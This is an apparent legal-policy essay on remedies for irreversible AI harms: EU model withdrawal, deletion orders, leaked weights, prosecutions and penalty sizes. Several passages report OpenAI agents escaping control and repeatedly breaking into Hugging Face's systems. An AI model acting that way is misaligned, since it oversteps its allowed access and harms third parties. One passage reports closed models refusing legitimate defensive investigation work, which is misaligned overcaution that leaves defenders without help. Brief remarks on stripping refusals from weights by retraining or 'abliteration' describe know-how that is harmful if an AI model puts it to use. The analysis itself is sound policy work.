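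The largest known change concerns state law. The July version would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law as that version's targets. The outline Trahan published on November 19 would leave in place state laws that are more protective than the federal one. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

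It may be hard to say whether the July bill or California's law is more protective. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the question of who would decide. The July bill would count any theft of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if nobody was hurt. California's law is weaker on that point but might be stronger on another, and a court would have to decide whether to compare the laws as a whole or rule by rule.

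### Withdrawing a model from the EU market

The EU's power to take a model off the market is in Article 93 of the AI Act. Under the official text, in the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request three kinds of measure from a provider "where necessary and appropriate":

1. steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as technical documentation, copyright policy and having a representative in the EU
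2. measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level
3. restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it.

The Commission can fine a provider that ignores its request. Systemic risks include loss of control and offensive hacking, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

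The duties most relevant to an irremediable breach, such as protecting model weights and reporting serious incidents, are in Article 55, which the first measure does not mention. The Commission would therefore have to use the second or third measure if a developer's security was poor.

The second requires an evaluation under Article 92. The AI Office must first consult a board of member states' representatives. It can then evaluate a model, either because the provider's answers were insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from its scientific panel. Article 92 also allows the European Commission to appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code.

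Before requesting any measure, the office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the case. This may be the quickest way to get a safeguard in place, since a company is less likely to challenge terms it proposed. If the provider does not settle, EU product rules that the Act adopts normally give it at least ten working days to respond before the Commission imposes a measure, though the Commission can shorten this period in an emergency.

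The third measure is the most drastic, but Article 93 does not make it depend on an evaluation. The wording alone would let the Commission withdraw a model more easily than order a new safeguard. An EU court would probably not allow that, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate and a judge would ask why a milder one was not enough.

Withdrawal works well for a model that customers use through the developer's servers, because the developer can block access from the EU. For downloaded weights, a recall depends on users deleting their copies. It does even less about an unreleased model, since there is nothing to withdraw, and the Commission cannot stop an experiment in California by closing the European market to it. The Commission's view that the Act can reach testing is also disputed. Four EU lawmakers say it does not, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will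 protect Europeans. Will they?*

Even if the Commission is right, the useful measure for a model in testing would be a safeguard, which requires evaluating the model and therefore having access to it. The New Indian Express reports that the EU needed months to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos model for testing, following US export control orders. A fine may not produce access if the developer's own government forbids it.

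On September 11, the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, warned that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before. By then, the AI Office had only required providers to supply information. Mondaq describes two sets of requests in August, one about safety, security and outside evaluations, and another about copyright and training data. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office titled them "Simple request for information", but under the Act it can fine a provider that ignores one or gives misleading answers.

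Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on December 4 that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies over their agents' intrusions, possibly in December or January. The Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. It has not announced any measure under Article 93.

### Deleting a model

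The FTC developed deletion orders in cases about unlawfully obtained data. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo storage app company. The FTC alleged that Everalbum turned on facial recognition by default for most users, after suggesting that they could choose whether to use it, and used their photos to develop technology it sold to businesses. Everalbum had to delete the models and algorithms it had built with users' photos and videos. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, collected data through a weight-loss app from children under 13 without their parents' permission. In 2022 it agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the data and destroy any algorithms derived from it. Rite Aid had to delete the images it had collected, along with any algorithms built from them, and tell other companies that held them to do the same.

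Deleting the data alone would have let these companies keep the models they had trained on it. All three settled, so no court had to decide whether the FTC could force deletion on a company that fought it.

Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown, accepts in *The Deletion Remedy* (2025) that these orders can deter violations and stop continuing harm, but argues that they can be grossly disproportionate because they require a company to destroy a model even if the unlawful data contributed very little to it. Wilf-Townsend proposes that courts consider how culpable the company was, compare the hardship on each side and ask whether a narrower order would work.

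Suppose a developer spent $500 million training a model on a billion documents, including 10,000 it had no right to use, and a license for those 10,000 would have cost $100,000. Deleting the model would cost the developer 5,000 times the price of the license, and customers would lose a product even though almost none of its value came from the violation. By contrast, a facial recognition model trained mostly on unlawfully used photos gets most of its value from the violation.

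To make a violation unprofitable, a proportionate order must still cost the developer more than compliance would have. A court can do this without destroying the model, by ordering the developer to pay money or to replace the model within a year.

Deletion also fails when other copies exist. Rite Aid could tell its business partners to delete images because it knew who they were, but a developer whose weights were stolen often does not know who has them. Destroying the developer's own copy would remove the only version anyone can supervise. It could also make things worse, because researchers might need that copy to learn what the stolen one can do, and investigators might need it as evidence. An authority worried about further leaks could instead order the developer to stop using the model and keep its copy offline.

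Some of a model's abilities may also survive in other models trained on its outputs. Deletion orders can cover those models if the same company owns them. Models that other companies have trained are much harder to reach, particularly if the training happened before anyone objected.

### Acting before there is proof

An authority that waits for proof that a model is dangerous may not get it until the permanent harm happens, but one that acts on weak evidence will sometimes stop a safe model. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how to compare the two mistakes.

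Suppose testers find signs that a model might escape its controls, and investigators need 45 days to learn whether the danger is real. Suspending the model for those 45 days would cost the developer and its customers $400 million. If the model keeps running, there is a 5 percent chance that it will cause $20 billion of permanent harm before the investigators finish. The expected harm from letting it run is therefore $1 billion, which is more than the $400 million cost of suspension, so suspension is the better choice even though it will probably turn out to have been unnecessary.

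Across 100 such cases, the authority would spend $40 billion on suspensions and prevent $100 billion in harm. In 95 of them, the developer could truthfully say afterwards that no harm would have occurred without the suspension. If suspension always prevents the harm, it breaks even at a 2 percent chance of harm. The next table covers suspensions that prevent the harm only half the time, perhaps because someone else is running a copy of the model.

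| Chance of harm without a suspension | Expected harm avoided if suspension always works | Expected harm avoided if it works half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $200 million | $100 million |
| 3% | $600 million | $300 million |
| 5% | $1 billion | $500 million |

If the risk of harm is 3 percent, a suspension that costs $400 million is worthwhile if it always works, but not if it works only half the time. If copies of the model are so widespread that a suspension would prevent nothing, it isn't justified, however strong the evidence of danger.

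This result depends on the harm being permanent. If the company could repair the same damage for $1 billion, the expected cost of waiting would be only $50 million, and the authority should usually let the investigators finish.

This calculation is weak because nobody knows the real numbers. An official who assumes a harm of $1 trillion could justify a suspension even if the chance of that harm were only 0.04 percent, which would allow almost any order against almost any capable model. A suspension can also do lasting damage, for instance if a small developer loses its customers. Testers may write down fewer warnings if each one could stop their employer's work. The Secretary of Commerce is a political appointee and might accept weaker evidence against a company the President dislikes.

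Those risks are a good reason to limit early orders, but only a weak reason to rule them out. The FRONTIER Act's basic design seems right, because it allows a 45-day order based on a preliminary judgment and requires more evidence for a longer one. It would be safer if a judge could review the first order within days. Under the Act, a judge can hear only constitutional claims until there is a final order. The EU has moved much more slowly. Twenty weeks after Hugging Face announced the attack, the Commission was still reading OpenAI's answers, and any protection in the meantime depended mostly on what OpenAI chose to do.

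Deletion should require much stronger proof than suspension. An authority can lift a suspension if the model turns out to be safe, but once the developer has destroyed every copy, it may have to train the model again from the beginning.

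## Leaked and stolen model weights

A deletion order works only if someone knows where every copy of a model is. After a leak, no one does, so leaked weights are the clearest case of a breach that cannot be remedied.

Model weights are easy to copy because they are only a file. The largest version of Meta's LLaMA, the subject of the first well-known leak, had 65 billion weights and took up about 130 gigabytes. That fits on a portable drive and can be sent over a one-gigabit internet connection in under 20 minutes. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take a little over two hours over the same connection. A stolen copy works as well as the original, which may have cost the developer hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

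The safeguards are easy to remove. A developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can retrain it on examples of compliance. Another method, "abliteration", finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and removes it. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless".

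A developer can send a website a takedown notice asking it to remove leaked weights on copyright grounds, but this works only if the website complies. A file-sharing network such as BitTorrent has no central host to ask, because everyone who downloads the file also passes pieces of it to others. Even a cooperative website operator might doubt the copyright claim, because US copyright protects human authorship and courts have not settled whether it covers numbers that a computer calculated.

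### LLaMA and Miqu

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. On March 3, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. About a week later, a programmer published software that could run the smallest version on a laptop. Meta got the code-sharing site GitHub to take down a program that helped people download the weights, but defended its policy of sharing models with researchers.

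The best-known official response came three months later, on June 6, when Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They criticized the company's lack of precautions and asked how it had assessed the risks before releasing LLaMA and what it had done since the leak. The letter had no legal force. Six weeks later, Meta published the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

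In the second leak, on January 28, 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called "Miqu" on Hugging Face. Users noticed that it resembled models from the French developer Mistral. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked copy of an old model. Mistral left the file online, and Mensch suggested that the person who posted it might credit the company. Lawmakers made no public intervention comparable to the senators' letter.

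Both models leaked after their developers gave copies to outsiders, so better security on the developers' own servers would probably not have prevented either leak. Neither model would be considered dangerous today, which helps explain the mild responses. Those responses are poor evidence of how a government would react to the loss of a current frontier model.

### No confirmed theft of frontier weights since

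No developer or government has publicly confirmed a leak or theft of a frontier model's weights in 2025 or 2026, though some incidents have sounded like one. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the users reached the restricted model by guessing its online location. They could use the model but did not get a copy of it. Value The Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* describes two other lapses, in which Anthropic exposed source code and OpenAI briefly let some customers select unreleased models.

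| Incident | What outsiders obtained | Did weights get out? |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Full weights | Yes |
| Miqu, 2024 | Compressed weights of an old model | Yes |
| Mythos, 2026 | Use of a restricted model | No |
| Anthropic source code | Nearly 2,000 files, exposed for about three hours | No |
| OpenAI's Codex menu | Brief use of unreleased models | No |

A company can usually end unauthorized use by cutting off access, as OpenAI did when it removed unreleased models from its menu. Leaked source code is as hard to recall as leaked weights, but it does not let anyone run the model.

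Politicians also use the word "stealing" for distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of a competitor's. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports that in July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios described Chinese developers' use of American models as stealing. Distillation can transfer some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. Securing the weights would therefore not prevent it, but monitoring customers' accounts might.

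The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. A spy who wants to use a model quietly has no reason to post it on a message board. The developer may not notice the theft, and in California it may not have to report the theft even if it does.

### What still helps after a leak

A developer that loses its model weights has no list of people to notify, unlike a hospital that loses patient records, so it must work out who is in danger based on what the model can do. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the first people to warn are those who maintain widely used software. Other developers may also need a warning, because the thief could have got in through a shared supplier.

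The developer's own copy can help these people prepare, because it can find the same flaws as the thief's copy. Engineers could run it on common software and fix what it finds. In a July letter defending open-weight models, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued that defenders need models as capable as those the attackers use. By the same reasoning, a developer that had limited a model to a few customers might sensibly give more defenders access once a thief has it. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, closed models refused to help with parts of the investigation because their safeguards mistook the work for an attack, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead.

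Tracing a leak to its source can identify the weakness that allowed it and prevent a second leak. If a developer puts a different hidden mark in each customer's copy, the mark in a leaked file will show whose copy it came from. Retraining the model may weaken the mark, so investigators should save the earliest leaked copy they can find.

Removing leaked files from large hosting sites can slow the spread, since many people will not look further. Cloud companies can also refuse to run a model they know is stolen. But Cerqueira Da Costa (2026), in *Free, Open, and Untouchable?*, shows that such barriers are weak even when the developer wants them. Meta declined to release some Llama models in the EU, but people there could easily get them elsewhere. In the United States, a government order to remove weights might also face a free-speech challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach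 to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends First Amendment protections in any system for licensing them.

### Prosecuting thieves and insiders

An outsider who breaks into a developer's servers commits a crime under ordinary hacking laws. But finding out who did it and bringing them to court is difficult, and may be impossible if they work for a foreign government.

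An insider is easier to find, but hacking law may not apply. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court decided that people who are allowed to access a file do not break the main federal hacking law by accessing it for an improper purpose. An engineer who was allowed to access the weights and copied them might therefore not have broken that law. Prosecutors would probably charge theft of trade secrets instead.

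Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, was found guilty of economic espionage in a case about trade secrets on AI infrastructure. Nobody accused Ding of taking model weights. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. During the same period, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and was founding another.

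A grand jury first indicted Ding in March 2024. On January 29, 2026, a trial jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of trade-secret theft, each carrying up to 10 years in prison, and seven of economic espionage, each carrying up to 15. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria found the evidence of this insufficient and threw out the espionage counts on August 20, but he let the trade-secret convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

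Prosecutors asked for nearly six years in prison, as Atkins reported in *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft* (2026). On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, as Miller reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026).

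The prison term was short compared with the maximum but longer than usual for the offense as the judge assessed it. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months, which Chhabria thought did not fully reflect how serious the theft was. Federal guidelines base the range for theft largely on the victim's financial loss, so a range that low suggests the court counted little or no loss. Basing sentences on loss could also produce the wrong sentence for stolen weights, because the developer still has its model and may lose few customers, while the main danger is to people who never did business with it.

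In August, Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. But at sentencing he called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Perhaps he meant that Ding copied files persistently but had no good plan for using them. A clumsy thief of model weights can do as much permanent damage as a skilled one, because publishing the file takes no skill.

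Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). If an insider has kept the only stolen copy, police can still recover it and the theft may be reversible. Early detection is therefore valuable, but it is hard to prove that no other copy exists. Ding began uploading files almost two years before the first indictment, which would have left plenty of time to pass on weights.

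Trade-secret law has another weakness when the insider acts out of conviction. Prosecutors must show that the thief meant to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner. An employee who published weights because they believed everyone should have them could argue that they had no such intent. Prosecutors could reply that other companies would obviously profit from a free frontier model.

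The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

On October 19, the State Department also sanctioned companies that the US government says were connected to the theft. They are Ding's company, Zhisuan, and the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three affiliates. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that the measures may include freezing their US assets. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan. Sanctions like these could make stolen weights less profitable for a foreign company that wants American customers or banks, but they would hardly affect a criminal group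 that has no use for either.

### Penalizing a developer for weak security

Google was the victim in the Ding case, and prosecutors did not charge it. A developer that loses dangerous weights may be a victim too, but it may also have broken a duty to protect them.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Code of Practice adds detail for its signatories, which must decide which attackers their security should withstand, including insiders and outside groups that do not work for a government. The Code's measures include encrypting the weights, recording which devices store them, restricting access to them and having independent experts test the security. Signatories can use other measures that achieve the same goals.

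California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights, according to National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026). The law sets no minimum level of security, so the Attorney General would have to prove that the company broke a promise in its framework.

SB 53 gives a cautious developer a reason to write vaguely, because a promise of "industry-leading security" is much harder to test against the company's records than a promise that "no employee can copy weights without a second person's approval." The Attorney General could also sue over a materially false statement about compliance with the framework, but the law protects statements the company made in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

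The European Commission would have to prove that the security was inadequate and that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. For signatories, at least, it could compare the company's security with the Code's measures. The theft alone would not be enough to prove a violation in either place. Suppose one developer follows every measure and loses its weights to a foreign intelligence agency, while another lets thousands of employees copy its weights but has not yet had a leak. The second developer is the one that probably broke its duty. If authorities investigate only after leaks, they will mostly miss companies like the second until it is too late to prevent one.

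Finding such a company requires inside information. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders cannot verify developers' security claims without access to material that companies legitimately keep confidential. They propose four levels of assurance for audits. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. An authority can demand documents that an auditor cannot, but it still needs staff who can tell whether the documents are complete.

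A case against the developer could also make it harder to convict the thief. Under US law, information is a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret. Ding's lawyers argued the documents in his case did not meet the legal definition. If a regulator had already found a developer's security inadequate, the accused insider's lawyers would quote the finding to the jury. Both cases could still succeed, because security can be reasonable for protecting business secrets but inadequate for a model that could help attack a power grid. The authorities would need to coordinate what they say about the same evidence, though.

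### Export controls on weights

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued the short-lived AI Diffusion Rule, which required a license to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad. The rule exempted open-weight models and closed models less powerful than the best open-weight ones, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. It would also have set security conditions for storing the most advanced American weights in other countries.

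On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department told its staff not to enforce the rule. It did not repeal the rule, which led to a dispute about whether it had to submit the announcement to Congress. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, decided that it did. The department formally removed the weights control on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the department also removed a related control on weights produced abroad. No US export control now applies specifically to model weights, though general rules, such as those on embargoed countries, may still cover them.

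A license requirement would not have stopped a thief, but it could have helped a prosecutor, because willfully exporting a controlled item without a license is a crime even if no foreign government benefits. The espionage counts against Ding failed on the question of benefit to a foreign government. But the control would not have helped against an insider who gave the weights to someone in the United States, and it would have burdened developers that run their own models in foreign data centers.

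The November rule concentrates on computing power instead. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work after a developer publishes weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious chokepoint, since weights are useless without hardware to run them. But the new license requirement applies to data centers that provide Chinese companies with more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A thief could run a copy of a large model on one or two eight-chip servers. The rule may make it harder to serve a stolen model to millions of people, or to train a successor, but it won't stop a small group from using one copy.

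### Why punish a leak if publishing is legal?

Publishing model weights is as irreversible as leaking them, but it is usually legal. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model and reported that the model outperformed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. Critics of penalties for leaks can reasonably ask why a company should be penalized for losing its weights when a competitor publishes its own.

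Part of the answer to this objection is that Moonshot chose to publish its weights, while a company whose employee steals its weights did not. That difference justifies punishing the employee, just as taking a book from a shop is theft even if another shop is giving the book away. It does not justify penalizing the developer, because the people whom a dangerous model might harm have not consented in either case.

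The case for penalizing developers depends more on capability. If anyone can already download an equally capable model, a leak adds little danger. The abandoned export rule followed this logic by exempting closed models weaker than the best open ones, and the EU's Code does the same with its security commitment. A leak can't be undone, but the leaked model may stay ahead of freely available ones for only months. A court should compare the stolen model with the open models that existed at the time of the theft, since people could have used the stolen one to do permanent harm before the open ones caught up.

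A developer that plans to publish a model can also test it first and decide not to release it. A thief may take a version that has not been fully tested or has not yet been trained to refuse dangerous requests. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* builds on this difference. It proposes that American developers publish capable models on a predictable schedule, once the models pass independent risk evaluations, in return for antitrust permission to cooperate on security.

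Actual releases don't always involve such tests. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the US government's voluntary review of new frontier models exempts American open-weight models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the review as a licensing system in practice and notes that the government has not published the framework behind it. If nobody outside the company tests an open model before its release, the public has little more protection than it would after a leak. In the EU, by contrast, the duty to evaluate models with systemic risk covers open models too. But Cerqueira Da Costa argues that the EU has little power over a foreign developer that has no office in Europe and earns nothing there. Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, has refused to pay about €100 million in European privacy fines.

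Open release also lets researchers study a model and defenders use it, as Hugging Face did, whereas only the thief benefits from stolen weights that are kept secret. These benefits are a good reason to allow some irreversible transfers, but they do not make a very dangerous model safe to publish. Under SB 53, a large developer that broke its security promises and lost such a model could owe a penalty, while one that deliberately published the same model with the required safety documents could owe nothing. A legislature that wanted to protect the public, and not just the developer's property, would apply the same capability test to stolen and published models.

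## How large a penalty must be to deter

A company deciding whether to pay for better security will compare the cost with the fine it risks by going without. Economists have a simple formula for how large that fine must be to deter, and by that formula the $1 million maximum in California's frontier AI law is too low to influence most of a large developer's decisions.

### Becker's condition

The formula comes from *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), an essay first published in 1968. Becker treated lawbreaking as an ordinary choice, assuming that people break a law if they expect to do better that way than by spending their time and money on something else.

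Suppose a company would gain *G* from a violation, the chance of punishment is *p* and the penalty is *F*. If the authority punishes the company, it ends up with *G* − *F*. If not, it keeps *G*. On average, it can expect

*p*(*G* − *F*) + (1 − *p*)*G* = *G* − *pF*

The violation is unprofitable if the chance of punishment times the penalty exceeds the gain (*pF* > *G*). The penalty must therefore be larger than the gain divided by the chance of punishment.

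If a company would save $50 million by skipping security work that the law requires, and has a 25 percent chance of being punished, the penalty must be more than $200 million to deter it. A $1 million penalty would cost the same company $250,000 on average, so it deters only violations worth less than that. Better detection would not help much, because even if punishment were certain, a $1 million penalty would not deter a violation worth $2 million.

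A gain of $50 million is small for this industry. The Los Angeles Times cites an August report that California had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. Fifty million dollars is less than 0.03 percent of that half, and a developer could plausibly gain more by cutting corners to release a model a few weeks early.

The 25 percent must include the chance of every step between the violation and the payment. If a breach has a 50 percent chance of coming to light, the authority then has a 70 percent chance of suing, and it wins 70 percent of its cases, the overall chance is slightly below 25 percent. Deterrence also depends on how likely the company's leaders think punishment is. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists overconfidence among the biases common in a young industry with many start-ups. To deter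 an executive who puts the chance of punishment at 5 percent, the penalty would have to be $1 billion.

Disgorgement cannot deter on its own unless punishment is certain. If a court takes back a $50 million gain in one case out of four, the company still keeps $37.5 million on average. California has asked for both disgorgement and civil penalties from OpenAI, and the penalties would have to make up the difference.

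An authority can raise either the chance of punishment or the penalty. Becker noted that catching more offenders costs money for police and courts, while a fine costs society almost nothing because it only moves money between parties. If offenders care only about the average result, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and fine those few enormously. But some offenders also care about risk. Becker reported that studies of seven serious crimes usually found that offenders responded more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment. Those studies covered crimes such as burglary and car theft, so they are weak evidence about companies.

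Very large, rare fines are also a problem when authorities make mistakes. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, an answer to Becker first published in 1970, Stigler (1974) notes that convicting innocent people encourages crime because it reduces the advantage of obeying the law. Suppose a careless company has a 25 percent chance of being penalized, and a careful one has a 5 percent chance of being penalized by mistake. Carelessness then adds only 20 percentage points to the risk, and the penalty needed to deter a $50 million gain rises from $200 million to $250 million. An AI developer accused over an incident that nobody fully understands could reasonably worry about being wrongly penalized.

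An authority could instead base the penalty on the harm. If the violation does $1 billion of damage, dividing by 25 percent gives a penalty of $4 billion. A company would then break the rule only if it gained more than the damage it caused, which Becker's approach allows because it counts the offender's gain as a benefit to society. Stigler objected that society does not value what a murderer gets from a murder. Becker's approach is easier to defend for AI, since a developer that skips a test may release a useful product sooner. But basing the penalty on harm requires an estimate of the harm, and nobody can say how much harm a stolen model will eventually do. The company's own records may at least show what it saved by breaking the rule.

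### What current laws allow

Four laws that could apply to a frontier developer have very different maximum penalties. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* reproduces the penalty clause of California's SB 53. New York Governor Kathy Hochul, announcing the RAISE Act in December 2025, gave its maximums as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The last column shows the result of applying Becker's condition to each maximum, assuming a 25 percent chance of punishment.

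| Law | Maximum penalty | Largest gain it deters |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | $1 million per violation | $250,000 |
| RAISE Act, New York | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $250,000, then $750,000 |
| AI Act, EU | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | €3.75 million, or more if turnover is above €500 million |
| Unfair Competition Law, California | $2,500 per violation for each defendant | $625 |

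Only the EU's maximum fine rises with a company's turnover. It would deter a developer with a turnover of €20 billion from a violation that earned it up to €150 million. The maximum reaches €200 million at a turnover of about €6.7 billion. Turnover is an imperfect measure, though, because a developer with a very powerful model can have little revenue. The maximum would then be at its floor of €15 million, however much money the developer had raised from investors.

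The Commission is also unlikely to start from the maximum. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, before fining a provider it must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, share its preliminary findings and hear the provider's reply. When setting the amount, it must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, along with any commitments the provider made. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

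Article 101 also requires fines to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and these aims can conflict. Suppose a provider saved €20 million by leaving its model weights poorly protected, and had a 10 percent chance of punishment. A dissuasive fine would have to exceed €200 million. The provider would argue that a fine ten times its gain is disproportionate. The article does not list the chance of detection among the factors for setting a fine, so the Commission would have to argue that a fine cannot be dissuasive unless it accounts for violators who escape punishment.

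### What counts as one violation

Under the laws that set a penalty for each violation, the total depends on what a court counts as one violation. This matters most in California's lawsuit against OpenAI, because a $2,500 penalty is trivial unless the court finds many violations.

The state could count the attack on Hugging Face as one violation. It could instead count as a separate violation each of the 80-odd losses of control that OpenAI reported, each of the 700 or so agents in the attack, or each action those agents took. Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's reconstruction put the number of actions at about 17,600. The state wants the penalty from each of the two defendants.

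| What the court counts | Number | Penalty for one defendant | Penalty for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hugging Face attack as a whole | 1 | $2,500 | $5,000 |
| Losses of control | 80 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Agents that attacked Hugging Face | 700 | $1.75 million | $3.5 million |
| Actions against Hugging Face | 17,600 | $44 million | $88 million |

Counting actions instead of incidents raises the penalty 220-fold, from $200,000 to $44 million. With a 25 percent chance of punishment, the lower penalty would deter only violations worth less than $50,000 to the violator, while the higher one would deter violations worth up to $11 million.

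The state can argue that each unauthorized action was unlawful, and that a person who broke into 100 houses would not expect to be charged with one burglary. OpenAI can reply that the number of actions mostly reflects how the software works. Shivam describes thousands of small decisions, as the agents searched for information and tried a new way in whenever one failed. A more skilled agent might have taken the same data in 50 steps and done just as much harm, but its developer would owe only $125,000. Counting incidents avoids this problem but penalizes a minor lapse in testing as much as a week-long attack.

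The deception claim could produce another count of violations, based on how many misleading statements OpenAI made or how many people saw them. California courts have accepted large counts of this kind. In 2022, an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted items such as brochures and charged $1,250 per violation. Under the same law, judges must consider how serious, persistent and willful the misconduct was, as well as the defendant's assets. A judge who accepts a high count can therefore choose a lower amount per violation.

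No court has decided how to count violations by AI agents, so a developer deciding how much to spend on containing its agents cannot know whether it risks thousands of dollars or tens of millions. If it thinks a court has a 10 percent chance of counting each action as a violation and a 90 percent chance of counting each incident, the average penalty is about $4.6 million. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation in its own suit against OpenAI. That is four times the amount used here, but the total would still depend on how the court counts violations.

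### The worse act has to cost more

Penalties have to rise with the seriousness of the offense, so that an offender who is going to break the law anyway still has a reason to choose the less harmful way. Stigler called this marginal deterrence. A legislature that responded to low maximums by applying one very large penalty to everything would lose it, because, in Stigler's example, a thief who will lose a hand for stealing $5 may as well steal $5,000.

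Suppose a developer could let a few customers use an unsafe model on its own servers, which would bring in $30 million, or publish the weights, which would bring in $50 million. Both are illegal, and each carries a 25 percent chance of a $100 million penalty. The expected penalty is $25 million either way, so the developer would make an average of $5 million from the first option and $25 million from the second. It would therefore publish the weights, even though it could later cut off the customers' access but could never recall published weights.

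To change that choice, the average penalties must differ by more than the $20 million difference in gains, so the penalty for publishing must be more than $80 million higher than the penalty for limited access. If the law caps penalties at $100 million, the penalty for limited access would have to be below $20 million, which would make that violation even more profitable. The better solution is to raise the maximum for the irreversible act, much as Texas sets a higher penalty for a violation that cannot be cured.

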